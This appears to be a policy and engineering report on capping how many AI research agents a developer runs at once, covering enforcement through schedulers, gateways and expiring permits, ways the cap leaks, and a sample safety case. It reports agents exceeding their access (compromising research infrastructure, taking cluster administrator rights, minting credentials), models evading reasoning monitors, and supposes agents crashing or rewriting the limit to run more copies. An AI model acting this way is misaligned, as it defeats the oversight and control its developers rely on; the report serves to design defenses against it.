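A uniform cap might slow safety work at Anthropic more than other research, because in July 2026 safety work used about 12% of the compute for AI-driven research but only 6% of the compute for all research. If the larger total includes AI-driven research, a uniform cut to that research would reduce safety compute by twice as large a percentage as total research compute. For example, if AI-driven work used a quarter of all research compute, cutting it to a tenth of its size would reduce safety compute by 45% and total research compute by about 23%.

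Chan and colleagues suggest that safety may be harder to speed up than capabilities because it is harder to measure, especially if AI systems hide their misbehavior. Exempting safety work from the cap might offset some of that disadvantage. The exemption would also appear to cover few agents. If safety's share of agents matches its 12% share of compute, it would cover only 3,600 of Anthropic's 30,000.

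The objection is that "safety" can be defined broadly or narrowly. According to Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Anthropic calls its figures conservative because it counted compute that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work. The company could have defended counting that compute as safety instead. If a further 20% of AI-driven compute served both purposes, this would raise the safety share from 12% to 32% and the number of exempt agents from 3,600 to 9,600, without changing what any of them did. Readers of the figures also interpret the label differently. Ghaffary describes the 6% to 12% as going toward "safety monitoring", a much narrower activity than safety research.

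A lot of work falls between safety and other research. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI that finds weaknesses in software, which helps both defenders and attackers. If safety work were exempt from the cap, every team with such a project would have a reason to call it safety. Anthropic expects its measurements to shift if developers coordinate on slowing down, and some of that shift could be a sincere change of priorities. An outsider who saw the safety share rise from 12% to 30% would have trouble telling how much of the increase came from relabeling.

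Compute may also be the wrong basis for deciding how many agents safety research needs. Anthropic has cautioned that some of this research depends more on human expertise than on computing power, according to Business Today. A team studying why a model deceives people might gain more from two experienced researchers than from another thousand agents.

An exemption for safety research is reasonable in principle if the cap is meant to slow the development of more capable models, though the difficulty is ensuring that work labeled as safety research really is safety research. The case for an exemption is much weaker if the cap is meant to limit harm, because an agent working on safety has the same weights as the others and can share their flaws. It may also do more sensitive work, such as running the experiments used to decide whether the next model is safe to release.

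Reserving places within the cap for safety research would give it most of the benefit of an exemption at less risk. If 2,000 of 10,000 places were reserved, labeling other work as safety research could change who gets the places but couldn't raise the total. Each mislabeled agent would also take one of the safety teams' 2,000 places, giving them a reason to object that they wouldn't have under an exemption.

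## Enforcing the limit through compute allocation and scheduling

A cap of 10,000 agents takes effect only if software blocks the 10,001st from starting. Developers already run software that could do this, because they have to share scarce chips among teams. Most of it counts things like dollars, programs or processors rather than agents.

### From launch to shutdown

Suppose a researcher requests an agent to find out why a training run crashed. The request is linked to the researcher's account, so the company's software can check whether that account has any budget left. A scheduler, which decides when and on which machines programs run, then starts a program to manage the agent. The scheduler can refuse to do so if the researcher's team is already using its full quota, the maximum amount of a resource it may use at once.

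The managing program gets text from the model by sending the agent's context to a gateway, a single address through which internal programs reach the company's models. The gateway checks the sender's identity and passes the request to one of many servers, each of which handles a limited number of sessions in a batch. In vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, the operator sets the maximum number of sequences a server may process in one step, and further requests wait.

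The model may then issue a command. In the service that OpenAI sells to outside programmers, OpenAI's software forwards the command to a container, a closed-off environment with its own files and tools. The software returns the output to the model, which uses it to select the next step, and the loop repeats until the model issues no more commands. At shutdown, the managing program should close the container and remove the agent from every count. If the program crashes first, the counts may still include the agent.

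| Where a limit can act | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Account's budget | Money or tokens spent | Many cheap agents running at once |
| Scheduler's quota | Programs or chips in use | Several agents managed by one program |
| Gateway | Sessions asking the model for text | Models that programs can reach another way |
| Server's batch limit | Sessions generating text at that moment | Agents waiting their turn |
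| Container service | Open containers | Agents that don't run code |

The batch limit does not cap the total number of agents. If 100 servers each process 50 sessions at a time, only 5,000 agents can generate text at any moment, but 50,000 could take turns. Counting containers can overstate the number of agents. When a model proposes several commands in one step, OpenAI's service can run them at the same time in separate container sessions, so a single agent might be counted as four.

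The gateway is the best place to count agents, because an agent can't make another decision without sending a request through it. But blocking an agent there does not stop the programs it has already started, such as a training run or a script that downloads files. A developer also needs to be able to stop the container those programs run in.

### Spending limits that companies already enforce

Many companies now limit each employee's AI use to save money. *Apple lowers internal AI usage budgets in move to reduce spending* (Gurman, November 2026) reports that Apple cut some engineers' daily limit from $300 to $200 in October and might cut it to $100 for some teams. Tesla allows its employees $200 a week. Digiday's *The case for and against AI token capping* describes similar limits at advertising agencies, including $50 a day at PMG. To enforce such a limit, a company has to link each request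 to a person or team, keep a running total and refuse requests that would exceed the limit. Capping the number of agents requires much the same system.

A spending limit is not yet a safety limit, though, partly because a daily budget doesn't restrict how many agents run at once. Compute in Anthropic's April experiment cost $22.50 per agent-hour. At that rate, $200 pays for almost nine hours of work by one agent or about five minutes by 100. If the model cost a tenth as much, $200 would pay for about five minutes by 1,000 agents. Gurman reports that Apple is directing some teams to cheaper models or to models that run on local devices. Either change saves money, but cheaper models let the same budget pay for more agents, and local models may run where a central gateway can't count them.

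Separate budgets don't enforce a single overall limit. *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (Willison, 2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that Uber allows each employee $1,500 a month per AI coding tool. Spending on one tool doesn't reduce the budget for another, so an employee with three tools could spend $4,500 a month.

The exceptions make sense for saving money but not for safety. Apple's employees can ask senior leadership for a higher limit. PMG may give a larger budget to staff who reach the limit more than once, and another agency, Brainlabs, moves people to a higher tier if their department head thinks the work is good. These companies want to cut waste without holding back productive staff, but a safety limit with the same rules would tend to rise whenever it began to restrict anyone.

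Dollars are an even weaker measure inside an AI developer, which runs its agents on chips it already owns or rents. By mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day, over three times Apple's new limit. The $600 figure is based on the prices customers pay rather than OpenAI's cost of running the agents. If OpenAI set each researcher's budget at customer prices and then halved those prices, each researcher could run twice as many agents.

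A company that limits use only to save money can let requests through when its meter breaks. An hour of unmetered use at Apple might produce a larger bill. If a developer's safety case depends on the assumption that no more than 10,000 agents are running, an hour without a limit could make that assumption false.

### How OpenAI stopped its training containers

On 20 July 2026, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training. It later restored the service with significant new restrictions. Compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams reorganized their work, and some compute moved to other models after further restrictions in August. The shutdown shows that much of OpenAI's training depended on one service that staff could switch off. A developer with a similar central service could use it to enforce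 a cap on parallel instances.

Switching a service off is easier than capping it because it requires no counting, but this switch-off did not cover everything. OpenAI's technical report describes several other steps on the same day, including blocking ExploitGym from running anywhere and removing 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving the family of research models behind the attack was shut down. They later found another version from that family, which had little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July. At least one version was therefore apparently still in use for up to six days after staff had reported the shutdown complete.

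It's also unclear whether the coding agents that researchers use every day depended on the same service. Use of these agents grew quickly that summer, so the shutdown can't have limited it for long.

### Quotas, queues and preemption

To enforce a cap, software has to check how many agents are running before it starts another, a step engineers call admission control. Kubernetes, an open-source system for running programs on a cluster of machines, has a simple version. Each team works in its own namespace, a separate area of the cluster, with a quota set by an administrator. Kubernetes' *Resource Quotas* explains that the quota can limit processors, memory, AI chips or the number of pods, the units in which Kubernetes runs programs. If the quota is 4,000 pods and 4,000 are running, Kubernetes rejects a request for another with an error. If every pod contains exactly one agent, the quota caps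 the number of agents.

The quota is a fixed number, so adding machines to the cluster doesn't raise it. That is useful for a developer whose hardware is growing quickly. But each quota covers only its own namespace, and a namespace without a quota has no limit.

Lowering a quota also has no effect on pods that are already running. If a developer cut the quota from 4,000 to 1,000 in an emergency, all 4,000 agents would carry on until they finished or somebody stopped them. Deadlines can shorten this delay. Kubernetes allows separate quotas for pods with and without a deadline, so an administrator could force every new agent to have a deadline by setting the quota for pods without one to zero. If no deadline were longer than six hours, the lower limit would take full effect within six hours.

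Kueue, an add-on to Kubernetes, makes requests wait for space instead of rejecting them. Kueue's *Cluster Queue* describes two ways to order the queue. Suppose 200 places are free and the oldest request is for a group of 500 agents. Under strict ordering, newer requests wait behind it, and the 200 places stay empty until another 300 open up. Under Kueue's default ordering, smaller requests can go ahead, which keeps the places full, but the group of 500 might wait a very long time.

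Teams that share a pool can also borrow unused quota from one another. In Kueue's example, one team has a quota of nine processors and another has 12. If the second team is running nothing, the first can use all 21. In Kueue, an administrator can limit how much each team borrows or lends. Borrowing makes each team's quota a soft limit, but the combined limit of 21 is still hard. A developer worried only about its total can therefore allow borrowing freely. If it is worried that hundreds of agents on one project will influence each other, as they did on OpenAI's message board, it should limit borrowing too.

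Slurm, a scheduler common on scientific supercomputers, can combine team and group limits. For example, three teams might each have a limit of 100 jobs and share a group limit of 200. If two teams reached their limits, the third could not run any jobs.

A team that has lent places to another may need them back. By default, Kueue makes the lender wait for the borrower's jobs to finish. An administrator can instead allow preemption, in which the scheduler stops a running job to make room for another. Kueue tries to stop as few jobs as possible, preferring to stop jobs that belong to borrowing teams, have low priority or started recently. It also records why it stopped each one, such as to make room for a higher-priority job. Borg, Google's internal scheduler, can also stop lower-priority jobs to make room for more important ones.

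The scheduler's priorities determine which agents stop when a developer lowers the cap. Safety tests needed for a release could have high priority, and non-urgent coding low priority. A preempted agent loses any work it has done since the managing program last saved its state. If the scheduler stops an agent halfway through a change to shared code, the code may no longer work.

### Ceilings in software and limits in hardware

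Suppose three teams have places for 4,000, 3,000 and 3,000 agents, and only the first has work overnight. With a hard ceiling for each team, 4,000 agents run and 6,000 places sit empty. With soft ceilings and unlimited borrowing, the first team can run 10,000 agents. A scheduler can combine both kinds of ceiling. Volcano's *Queue Resource Management* describes queues with an upper limit and a lower "deserved" amount, which a queue may exceed while the others have no jobs. The first team could have a deserved amount of 4,000 and an upper limit of 6,000, leaving 4,000 places empty overnight.

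A developer could instead confine its agents to a fixed set of machines with no connection to the rest. This is a stronger barrier than a quota in one respect, because an agent that took control of the scheduler could rewrite a quota but couldn't add chips. But it wastes more hardware, because the machines can't run anyone else's experiments when the agents are idle. Moving machines in or out also takes longer than changing a quota.

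A fixed set of machines limits the number of agents only indirectly, by limiting computing power. If each agent's context became a fifth as long, machines chosen to hold 10,000 agents could hold 50,000. The hardware limit is most useful as a backup in case the software that counts agents fails.

### A cap of 10,000 agents across three clusters

Suppose a developer has three clusters that can each run 5,000 agents. It could cap the total at 10,000 with separate quotas of 4,000, 3,000 and 3,000. The clusters wouldn't need to communicate, so a network fault couldn't break the cap. But if the first cluster failed, the other two could run only 6,000 agents between them, despite having the hardware for 10,000.

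With a shared counter, agents can use whichever cluster has room. Kueue has a beta feature for this. According to its documentation, a manager cluster holds its own quota, and each job must reserve part of that quota before the manager copies it to the worker clusters. The manager keeps the copy in the cluster that accepts the job and deletes the others. The developer could set the manager's quota at 10,000 agents and each worker's at 5,000.

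Kueue's documentation recommends setting the manager's quota equal to the workers' combined quota, since a much lower quota may leave hardware unused. Here, the cap is meant to keep agents from using capacity that could run 5,000 more of them, although those chips can do other work. Since version 0.18, Kueue has offered an option that keeps the two totals equal automatically. A developer with a cap should leave this option off, because it would raise the limit with each new cluster without anyone deciding to.

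Kueue still counts jobs, and one job can manage many agents, so the developer needs to count the agents themselves. In the design below, which uses invented numbers, a small database issues a permit for every agent. The permit identifies the agent, its parent and the employee responsible. The gateway and the container service refuse any request without a valid permit.

Each agent needs its own permit so that agents can be counted accurately. Before July, many of OpenAI's research workloads shared a login for the package service, so that login alone couldn't show whether ten agents or 10,000 were using it. The database must also check the total and issue the permit in a single step that no other request can interrupt. Otherwise, two clusters could both see room for one more agent and each start one, exceeding the cap.

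#### Permits that expire

Each permit lasts ten minutes, and the program managing the agent renews it every five. If that program crashes, the agent's place under the cap becomes free within ten minutes. Suppose agents run for three hours on average, so the company starts about 3,300 an hour, and 2% of them crash without giving up their places. Crashed agents would hold about 11 places at most with ten-minute permits, compared with about 1,600 with 24-hour permits.

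The gateway and the container service have to cut an agent off when its permit expires, even in the middle of a reply. Otherwise, the database could give the agent's place to another agent while the first was still running. Clocks on different machines differ slightly, so the database should wait another minute before reusing the place.

#### Subagents

Every subagent needs a permit from the shared 10,000 and also counts toward its parent's allowance. Suppose an agent has an allowance of 20, including itself. If it starts five subagents and each of them tries to start three more, the group would contain 21 agents, so the database rejects the last one. When the original agent stops, the database does not renew any of its descendants' permits, and they stop within ten minutes.

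This rule can cause a deadlock. If all 10,000 places belong to agents that are waiting for subagents to start, none of them can continue. The developer could reserve places for subagents when it starts the parent, but some of those places would go unused. Alternatively, an agent that can't get a subagent could do the work itself, but this would take longer.

#### When the counter is unreachable

If the gateway can't reach the database, it lets agents with unexpired permits continue but accepts no new agents. Running agents pause five to ten minutes into an outage, when their permits expire. A database that works 99.9% of the time is unavailable for about 43 minutes a month. If that were a single outage, the company would lose about 5,900 agent-hours, less than 0.1% of the 7.2 million that 10,000 agents work in a month. An interruption shorter than five minutes would only delay new agents.

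The alternative, letting agents start unchecked during an outage, would avoid the lost hours, but the number of agents could rise to the 15,000 that the hardware can hold. It would also give an agent trying to run more copies of itself a reason to crash the database. This is plausible, since OpenAI's agents crashed its package service with heavy traffic in July. When a safety case relies on the cap, refusing new agents is well worth the small loss of work.

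The developer can make outages rarer by keeping a copy of the database in each cluster and requiring two of the three copies to agree on every permit. If one cluster failed, the other two would then keep working normally. If a network fault cut off one cluster without damaging it, its agents would have to pause, leaving the hardware for up to 5,000 agents idle.

The database could give each cluster 200 spare permits in advance, so that clusters could keep starting agents during a brief fault. These permits would count toward the cap of 10,000, so the cap would still hold, but as many as 600 might be unused at any time.

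### How the limit can fail

The scheduler, the gateway and the permit database will each keep their own count of running agents, and the counts can diverge. If the database lists 9,700 agents and the gateway's records suggest 10,400, the cap may already have failed. The displayed status can also be wrong when everything else is working. According to Kueue's documentation, the status of some types of job on the manager cluster may not match what is happening on the worker. A developer should compare the counts every few minutes and act on the highest one until somebody explains the difference.

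Orphaned sessions are agents that keep running after the parent or person who started them has gone. In the permit design, a managing program would keep renewing their permits even though the parent has stopped or the employee has moved to other work. Staff looking only for heavy use could easily overlook these sessions, just as OpenAI at first overlooked the model version with little traffic.

When many programs are waiting for permits, they can also cause a retry storm, because each may try again whenever the database refuses its request. If 5,000 waiting programs retry every second, the database receives 5,000 requests a second on top of about 33 renewals. If that makes the renewals fail, running agents pause and then join the queue for new permits. An early sign is a steep rise in refusals without a rise in the number of programs requesting permits. To prevent the storm, the developer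 can make programs wait longer after each refusal, randomize the wait so they don't all return together, and process renewals first. Recent versions of Kueue can report how many jobs are waiting and whether they are waiting for quota or for another check, which would help staff distinguish a busy day from a fault.

Emergency exemptions can also defeat the cap, but more slowly. A team with a deadline might get 500 extra instances for a weekend and keep them because nobody remembers to take them back. Ten such exemptions would raise a cap of 10,000 to 15,000. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) used published safety frameworks and other public documents to model how a typical AI developer controls its internal agents. The documents identified someone with the authority to expand deployment but nobody with matching authority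 to reduce it. Developers may have such a person without saying so publicly. Still, every exemption should have an end date, and somebody should regularly add up the exemptions in force.

Some agents may never enter the count. By default, Kueue does not manage jobs that lack a label assigning them to a queue, so these jobs can start immediately. Kueue's *Setup manageJobsWithoutQueueName* explains how administrators can change this setting. The cloud company Verda documents a related problem in which jobs in a namespace that Kueue doesn't manage run without any check and don't appear in its list of workloads. The count can therefore look low because the limit isn't working. A better warning sign is chips that are busy when no permit or approved job accounts for them. Any count still covers only the computing power that the company's own systems can detect.

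For a developer worried about misaligned agents, the most serious failure is the agents changing the limit themselves. Kubernetes recommends restricting who can edit or delete a quota, but someone with full administrator rights over the cluster could normally remove that restriction too. OpenAI's agents gained such rights over a research cluster on 19 July. On the same day, other agents used key material left over from an earlier break-in to create new administrator credentials for the package service. Removing the old accounts would not have kept these agents out, because they could keep making new credentials.

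The permit database should run on separate machines that have their own credentials and run no agents. The key that makes a permit valid should never be on a machine that agents can reach. If the limit changes without a matching approval, the system should trigger an alarm and restore the previous value.

Employees can raise a limit too, and they may have legitimate access. Carlucci and colleagues found that public documents specify controls on access, commands and sandboxes, but not who writes the rules those controls enforce. A developer should name the person responsible for the 10,000 figure and require a second person to approve any increase. Neither should be a manager whose project is waiting for agents.

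## Keeping the limit from leaking to other models and growing with efficiency

Even if nobody changes the 10,000 figure, researchers may get around it by switching to a model that the cap doesn't cover, getting more work out of each copy, or having another company run the agents. The best public evidence of such a shift comes from OpenAI, which restricted one class of models in August 2026 and then measured where the computing power went.

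### What happened when OpenAI restricted Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the "Critical" level of cyberattack skill defined in its internal policy on dangerous capabilities. From then on, Astra had to run in research environments with higher security. The added security included stronger sandboxes, tighter network controls and monitoring whenever Astra used tools, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Staff had to move each workload to the new environments before it could resume, starting with safety and alignment work. A significant number of workloads were still on hold on 18 August.

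OpenAI reported in September that the GPUs (the most common kind of accelerator) allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the week after the restriction. Allocation to other model classes rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. These figures cover reinforcement learning workloads, not the number of agents. OpenAI considers them consistent with researchers moving some training and experiments to other models, and staff also described finding new uses for the chips. OpenAI expects the same to happen whenever new controls restrict part of its research, because computing power is valuable and flexible.

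OpenAI doesn't give the size of either group, but the percentages imply it. If Astra-class models had $A$ GPUs beforehand and the others had $B$, then

$$0.172B = 0.85 \times 0.592A,$$

so $B$ was about 2.9 times $A$. The next table applies this ratio to every 1,000 GPUs in the measured workloads.

| | Before the restriction | In the following week |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 255 | 104 |
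| Other models | 745 | 873 |
| Total | 1,000 | 977 |

Astra-class work therefore dropped from about a quarter of the total to about a tenth after the restriction, while the total fell by only about 2%.

The 85% may overstate how much work moved. Activity was already low at the start of August, after the July shutdown of OpenAI's training containers and the two-week pause in reinforcement learning. Some of the rise in activity on other models could have come from teams restarting work they would have restarted anyway. If such restarts accounted for 10 of the 17.2 percentage points, substitution replaced little more than a third of the lost Astra work. A single week of data with no comparison group isn't enough to separate the two causes.

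The July shutdown, by contrast, affected all models. Researchers had no unrestricted model to switch to, and total compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply. The chips may still have been used for work outside reinforcement learning, which OpenAI's figures don't cover.

### From training runs to agents

OpenAI restricted where Astra could run, not the number of copies, and teams could bring Astra work back once they met the new requirements. But a cap on the number of agents would keep pushing work elsewhere for as long as it was in place.

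GPU counts are also a poor guide to the number of copies. In the table, Astra-class models lose 151 GPUs and other models gain 128. If each copy of the other models needed half as many GPUs as an Astra-class copy, the 128 GPUs would run about 70% more copies than the 151 had run. A developer's total compute could therefore fall slightly while its number of agents rose.

Researchers might switch coding agents to another model even more readily than training runs. Moving a training run to another model takes engineering work, but a researcher who can't start an Astra agent may only have to choose another name from a menu. But some tasks may be too hard for the second-best model, and researchers would wait instead. A developer could measure how often researchers switch by recording each refused request and checking whether the same person started a different model within the next hour.

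### Capping one model or all of them

Moving work to another model is acceptable if that model is safer, and it may be the purpose of the cap. But the next best model is not always safer. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face and that Astra did not. OpenAI's safety overview of Astra says that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions in OpenAI's tests. It also says that Astra-class models could evade monitors that read their reasoning, though mainly in tests that instructed them to try.

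A cap on Astra alone could therefore move work to Sol, which breaks rules more often but has weaker hacking skills. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Astra breaks a rule half as often as Sol but does three times the damage each time. Astra's expected harm per agent-day is then 1.5 times Sol's, so moving a task to Sol cuts the expected harm by a third if the task takes the same number of agent-days. If Sol needs 50% more agent-days, the benefit disappears. A gap of that size is plausible, since Fortune also describes Astra as the more efficient of the two.

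The safeguards on the other model also matter. In August, OpenAI required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations involving tools for models at least as capable as Sol. Work that moved from Astra to Sol would have stayed under that monitoring, but work that moved to a weaker model might not have. OpenAI doesn't say which models received the extra GPUs.

A cap on all models closes this route, but staff would resist it more. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI asked 101 people in its research organization what they would give up to keep using the best coding agents for three months. The median respondent would have given up 30% of the team's compute or, in answer to a separate question, 40% of its staff. The survey asked about losing the agents altogether, so a cap that left most of them running should be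 a smaller loss. It would still start to restrict people quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers, at API prices, was recently doubling about every month. At that rate, use would reach a cap set at four times its present level in about two months.

A developer can combine the two by capping the total at 10,000 and Astra at 2,000 of those. If it later lowers the Astra limit to 500, researchers will probably fill the 1,500 freed places with Sol. The developer should decide in advance how many of those places to withdraw. A developer that trusts Sol more can keep them all, but one that wants fewer agents overall has to withdraw all 1,500.

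### How efficiency loosens a cap

A cap that covers every model still becomes less restrictive as models improve. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated in *The Price of Progress* how fast the price of a given level of performance falls. They calculated the cost of running each model on a test by multiplying the tokens it used by the price per token at the time, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Among models with equal scores, this cost fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year. A developer that limited its agents to $1 million a day at market prices could therefore, a year later, buy work that would previously have cost $5 million to $10 million.

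The estimate varies a lot between tests. On graduate-level science questions, the price fell by a factor of 5.3 per year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.4 to 11.5. On competition mathematics, it fell by a factor of 11.7 per year. On software engineering, the closest of the three to what internal agents do, the factor was 4.7, but the interval was 0.7 to 32, so the price may not have fallen at all.

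Part of the decline comes from competition between sellers, which doesn't help a developer get more from its own chips. To isolate technical progress, Gundlach and colleagues looked at models with freely available weights. Many companies can serve these models, so they sell for close to what they cost to run. After also removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they found that better algorithms reduced the cost by a factor of about three each year.

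A cap on the number of copies loosens as each copy becomes more capable. OpenAI reported in November that its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35% between March and October 2026. If 1,000 agents each attempted one such task, about 350 would now succeed instead of 130, though researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegate. Each copy can also use more computing power. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best-scoring model on a test rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, even as the cost of matching an older score fell.

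| What the cap fixes | What grows under it | Estimated growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Spending at market prices | Work at a given level of performance | 5 to 10 times |
| Accelerator-hours | Work at a given level of performance | about 3 times, plus gains from newer chips |
| Number of copies | Inference cost of the best model on a test | 3 to 18 times |

Newer estimates leave the rate uncertain. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that the computing cost of a fixed workload falls by a factor of four or more each year, but it relies partly on Gundlach and colleagues for the algorithmic part. It also cites Emberson and Roodman (2026), who found that the price of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of 13 a year on average. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. That implies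 about 1.8 times as much agent inference from each unit of computing power, which probably leaves out some of the gains from better models.

*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) tried to track the price of a completed task, which would be the most useful measure for a cap on agents. Its data could not show whether that price had risen or fallen, mainly because it had to apply token counts from the summer of 2026 to all earlier months. A developer should therefore measure efficiency gains by rerunning a fixed set of its own tasks with each new model and recording the accelerator time they take.

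Developers can also use extra training to make models more efficient to run. Tadepalli cites an estimate that increasing training compute by 10 to 100 times can cut the computing power needed to run an equally capable model to about a tenth. If a cap covers inference but not training, a developer could train a smaller model for longer and run far more copies within the same accelerator-hours. The extra training would be expensive, but it would reduce the computing power needed for every copy.

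### Three ways to correct for it

#### Scheduled re-basing

Re-basing means lowering the cap on a fixed timetable to offset the expected gain in efficiency. Suppose a developer allows its agents 2,000 accelerators and expects each to do 3.2 times as much work after a year, which is Gundlach and colleagues' algorithmic estimate for science questions. To keep the total work constant, it would cut the cap to 625 after a year, or by about 25% every quarter. A developer willing to let the work double each year would cut the cap to 1,250 after the first year.

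Re-basing is easy to explain and doesn't require anyone to measure research progress, but the rate it uses is uncertain. The 90% interval around 3.2 runs from about 1.5 to 6.8, so the right cap after a year could be anywhere from about 300 to 1,300 accelerators. A single rate may also be wrong for some of the work. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell by a factor of 31 a year for models in the highest range of science scores, but by a factor of only 1.7 for those in the lowest.

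Efficiency can jump the day a new model arrives, so the developer should re-base the cap then as well as each quarter. Any resulting reduction should happen automatically unless someone with authority over the cap approves an exception. If every reduction needed approval, a busy company could keep an outdated cap by delaying the decision.

#### Weighting copies by capability

A developer could give each copy a weight and cap the total. If a Sol agent counts as one and an Astra agent as two, a cap of 10,000 allows 10,000 Sol agents, 5,000 Astra agents or a mixture. This single rule handles both drift and switching between models, because stronger models count for more.

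Choosing the weights is difficult. Astra scores 166 on Epoch AI's capabilities index and Sol scores 162, so weights proportional to the scores would make an Astra agent count only 2.5% more than a Sol agent, which is surely too little. Cunningham and colleagues estimated from a survey that each point makes AI research about 9% more productive, though they consider that estimate too high. With weights based on it, an Astra agent would count 1.4 times as much as a Sol agent. On OpenAI's own version of the index, its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which would raise the weight of its best model about fourfold each year.

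Researchers will also favor whichever model the weights undervalue. If an Astra agent counts as 1.4 but does the work of three Sol agents, everyone has a reason to use Astra, and the total work rises without breaking the cap. If a developer is worried about harm, an agent's weight should reflect what it could do with its permissions, not how productive it is. A four-point difference on a general index doesn't show that OpenAI suspected Astra, but not Sol, of critical hacking ability, so someone would have to judge each model separately.

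#### Limits tied to measured output

The developer could instead limit progress itself, for example to 15 points a year on a capabilities index, and reduce the number of agents whenever progress exceeds that rate. The developer would not need to forecast efficiency gains, because any that matter should raise the score.

The measurements aren't good enough to support this on their own. Epoch AI puts progress at 14 points a year since late 2024, compared with OpenAI's 16.4 since August 2025. OpenAI would exceed a limit of 15 on one measure but not the other, partly because the periods differ. METR (2026) describes the available evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research as imperfect. Most benchmarks of AI research, for instance, don't report how well people do on the same tasks, and their problems are often unlike those at the frontier. Agents might also spend months on a new training method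 before any model's score reflects it, and lowering the cap then would be too late to slow that advance.

Re-basing is the most practical main rule for a cap on accelerator-hours, and the developer can check the assumed rate against measured output. If the cap has fallen on schedule for a year and models are still improving faster than intended, the developer should increase the cuts. For a cap on copies, the developer should instead re-estimate the risk per agent-day when a new model arrives and measure how much review its work requires. If one new agent creates as many serious alerts as three old ones, a cap based on review capacity should fall to a third of its previous level.

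### Moving work across the company's boundary

AI companies already lease large amounts of computing power to each other. According to *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), xAI and SpaceX leased all of the Colossus 1 data center, with more than 200,000 accelerators, to Anthropic for about $1.25 billion a month. A cap that covered only machines a developer owned would miss every agent running on leased ones, so the cap should cover agents that work for the developer, wherever they run.

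That definition also covers partners. A contractor could run 5,000 agents on its own chips, under its own accounts, and send the developer finished code. The contract should require the contractor to get a permit from the developer's database for each agent, or at least to stay within a fixed share of the cap. The developer would have to trust the contractor's count or arrange to inspect it.

A developer can also undermine a cap by leasing out the chips it no longer uses. If it leases 2,000 accelerators to a rival without a cap, its own research may slow while research across the industry doesn't. This matters little if the cap exists to limit harm from the developer's own agents. But if the aim is to slow AI development generally, the developer would have to leave the chips idle or restrict what customers do with them.

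When a developer buys access to a rival's model, the agents it runs may fall under neither company's cap. The rival counts them as customer use, and the developer may leave them out because it did not build the model, even though they could write its training code. Models whose weights anyone can download create the same problem. The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* reports that Hugging Face turned to one of these, GLM 5.2, when closed models failed to help it respond to the July attack. Epoch AI estimates that such models trail closed ones by only six to seven months in cyber skills, so they are capable substitutes. A developer can limit the problem by routing requests for outside models through its own gateway and requiring the same permits as for its own models.

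The hardest shift to detect may be relabeling internal agents as customer use. If a company with 10,000 internal agents and a million customer agents ran another 10,000 research agents through customer accounts, it would double its internal work but add only 1% to customer traffic. The accounts might belong to a subsidiary, or to employees using the public product. Payment is a poor test, since a company can bill its own research department at API prices. A better test is who assigns the work and who uses the results. An agent that improves the developer's next model at the developer's request should count toward the cap even if an outside customer pays for it.

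## Showing that the cap holds: the safety case and the outside check

A developer can look up how many agents it is running, but regulators, rivals and the public can't, so they have to take a published cap on trust until someone independent checks it. The developer first has to write down what the cap is supposed to achieve, because that determines what an inspector needs to look for.

### A sample safety case

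In *Safety Cases* (2024), an early account of safety cases for AI, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues described four kinds of argument: that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls around it would prevent one, that it can be trusted even though it could cause one, and that credible AI advisers judge it safe. A cap on copies is a control, so it supports the second kind of argument.

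The sample below is for an invented developer and reuses the earlier figures for alerts and reviewers. It covers every agent working for the developer, on any model or hardware, that can change shared code, launch experiments or use the internet without approval.

1. No more than 9,000 agents run at once. (Evidence: permit records matched against accelerator use, and surprise tests of the ceiling.)
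2. The monitor raises at most one serious alert a week for every 200 agents running. (Evidence: six months of alert records, with a new measurement for each new model.)
3. Reviewers can investigate 50 serious alerts a week. (Evidence: records of how long past investigations took.)
4. The monitor sees every agent's actions and catches at least 90% of serious misbehavior. (Evidence: trials in which staff tell agents to misbehave.)
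5. An agent that misbehaves can't do irreversible harm within a week. (Evidence: attempts to escape from containers, reach the weights and delete backups.)
6. Therefore, a person investigates at least 89% of serious misbehavior within a week, before it can do irreversible harm.

The first three premises establish how quickly people respond. With 9,000 agents, the monitor raises up to 45 alerts a week. In the simple queueing model used earlier, a team that can handle 50 alerts a week leaves only 0.7% of alerts waiting longer than a week. Multiplying the other 99.3% by the monitor's 90% catch rate gives 89%. A real safety case would also have to explain why the remaining 11% is tolerable.

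Suppose the first premise is false because a faulty counter lets 12,000 agents run. The monitor now raises 60 alerts a week, and the backlog grows by ten each week. After 20 weeks, 200 alerts are waiting and a new one takes four weeks to reach a person. The developer tested the agents' permissions against a delay of only one week, so an agent might now have time to do irreversible harm even though its permissions haven't been loosened. If the extra 3,000 agents were running at a contractor instead, the monitor might not cover them at all, and the fourth premise would fail too.

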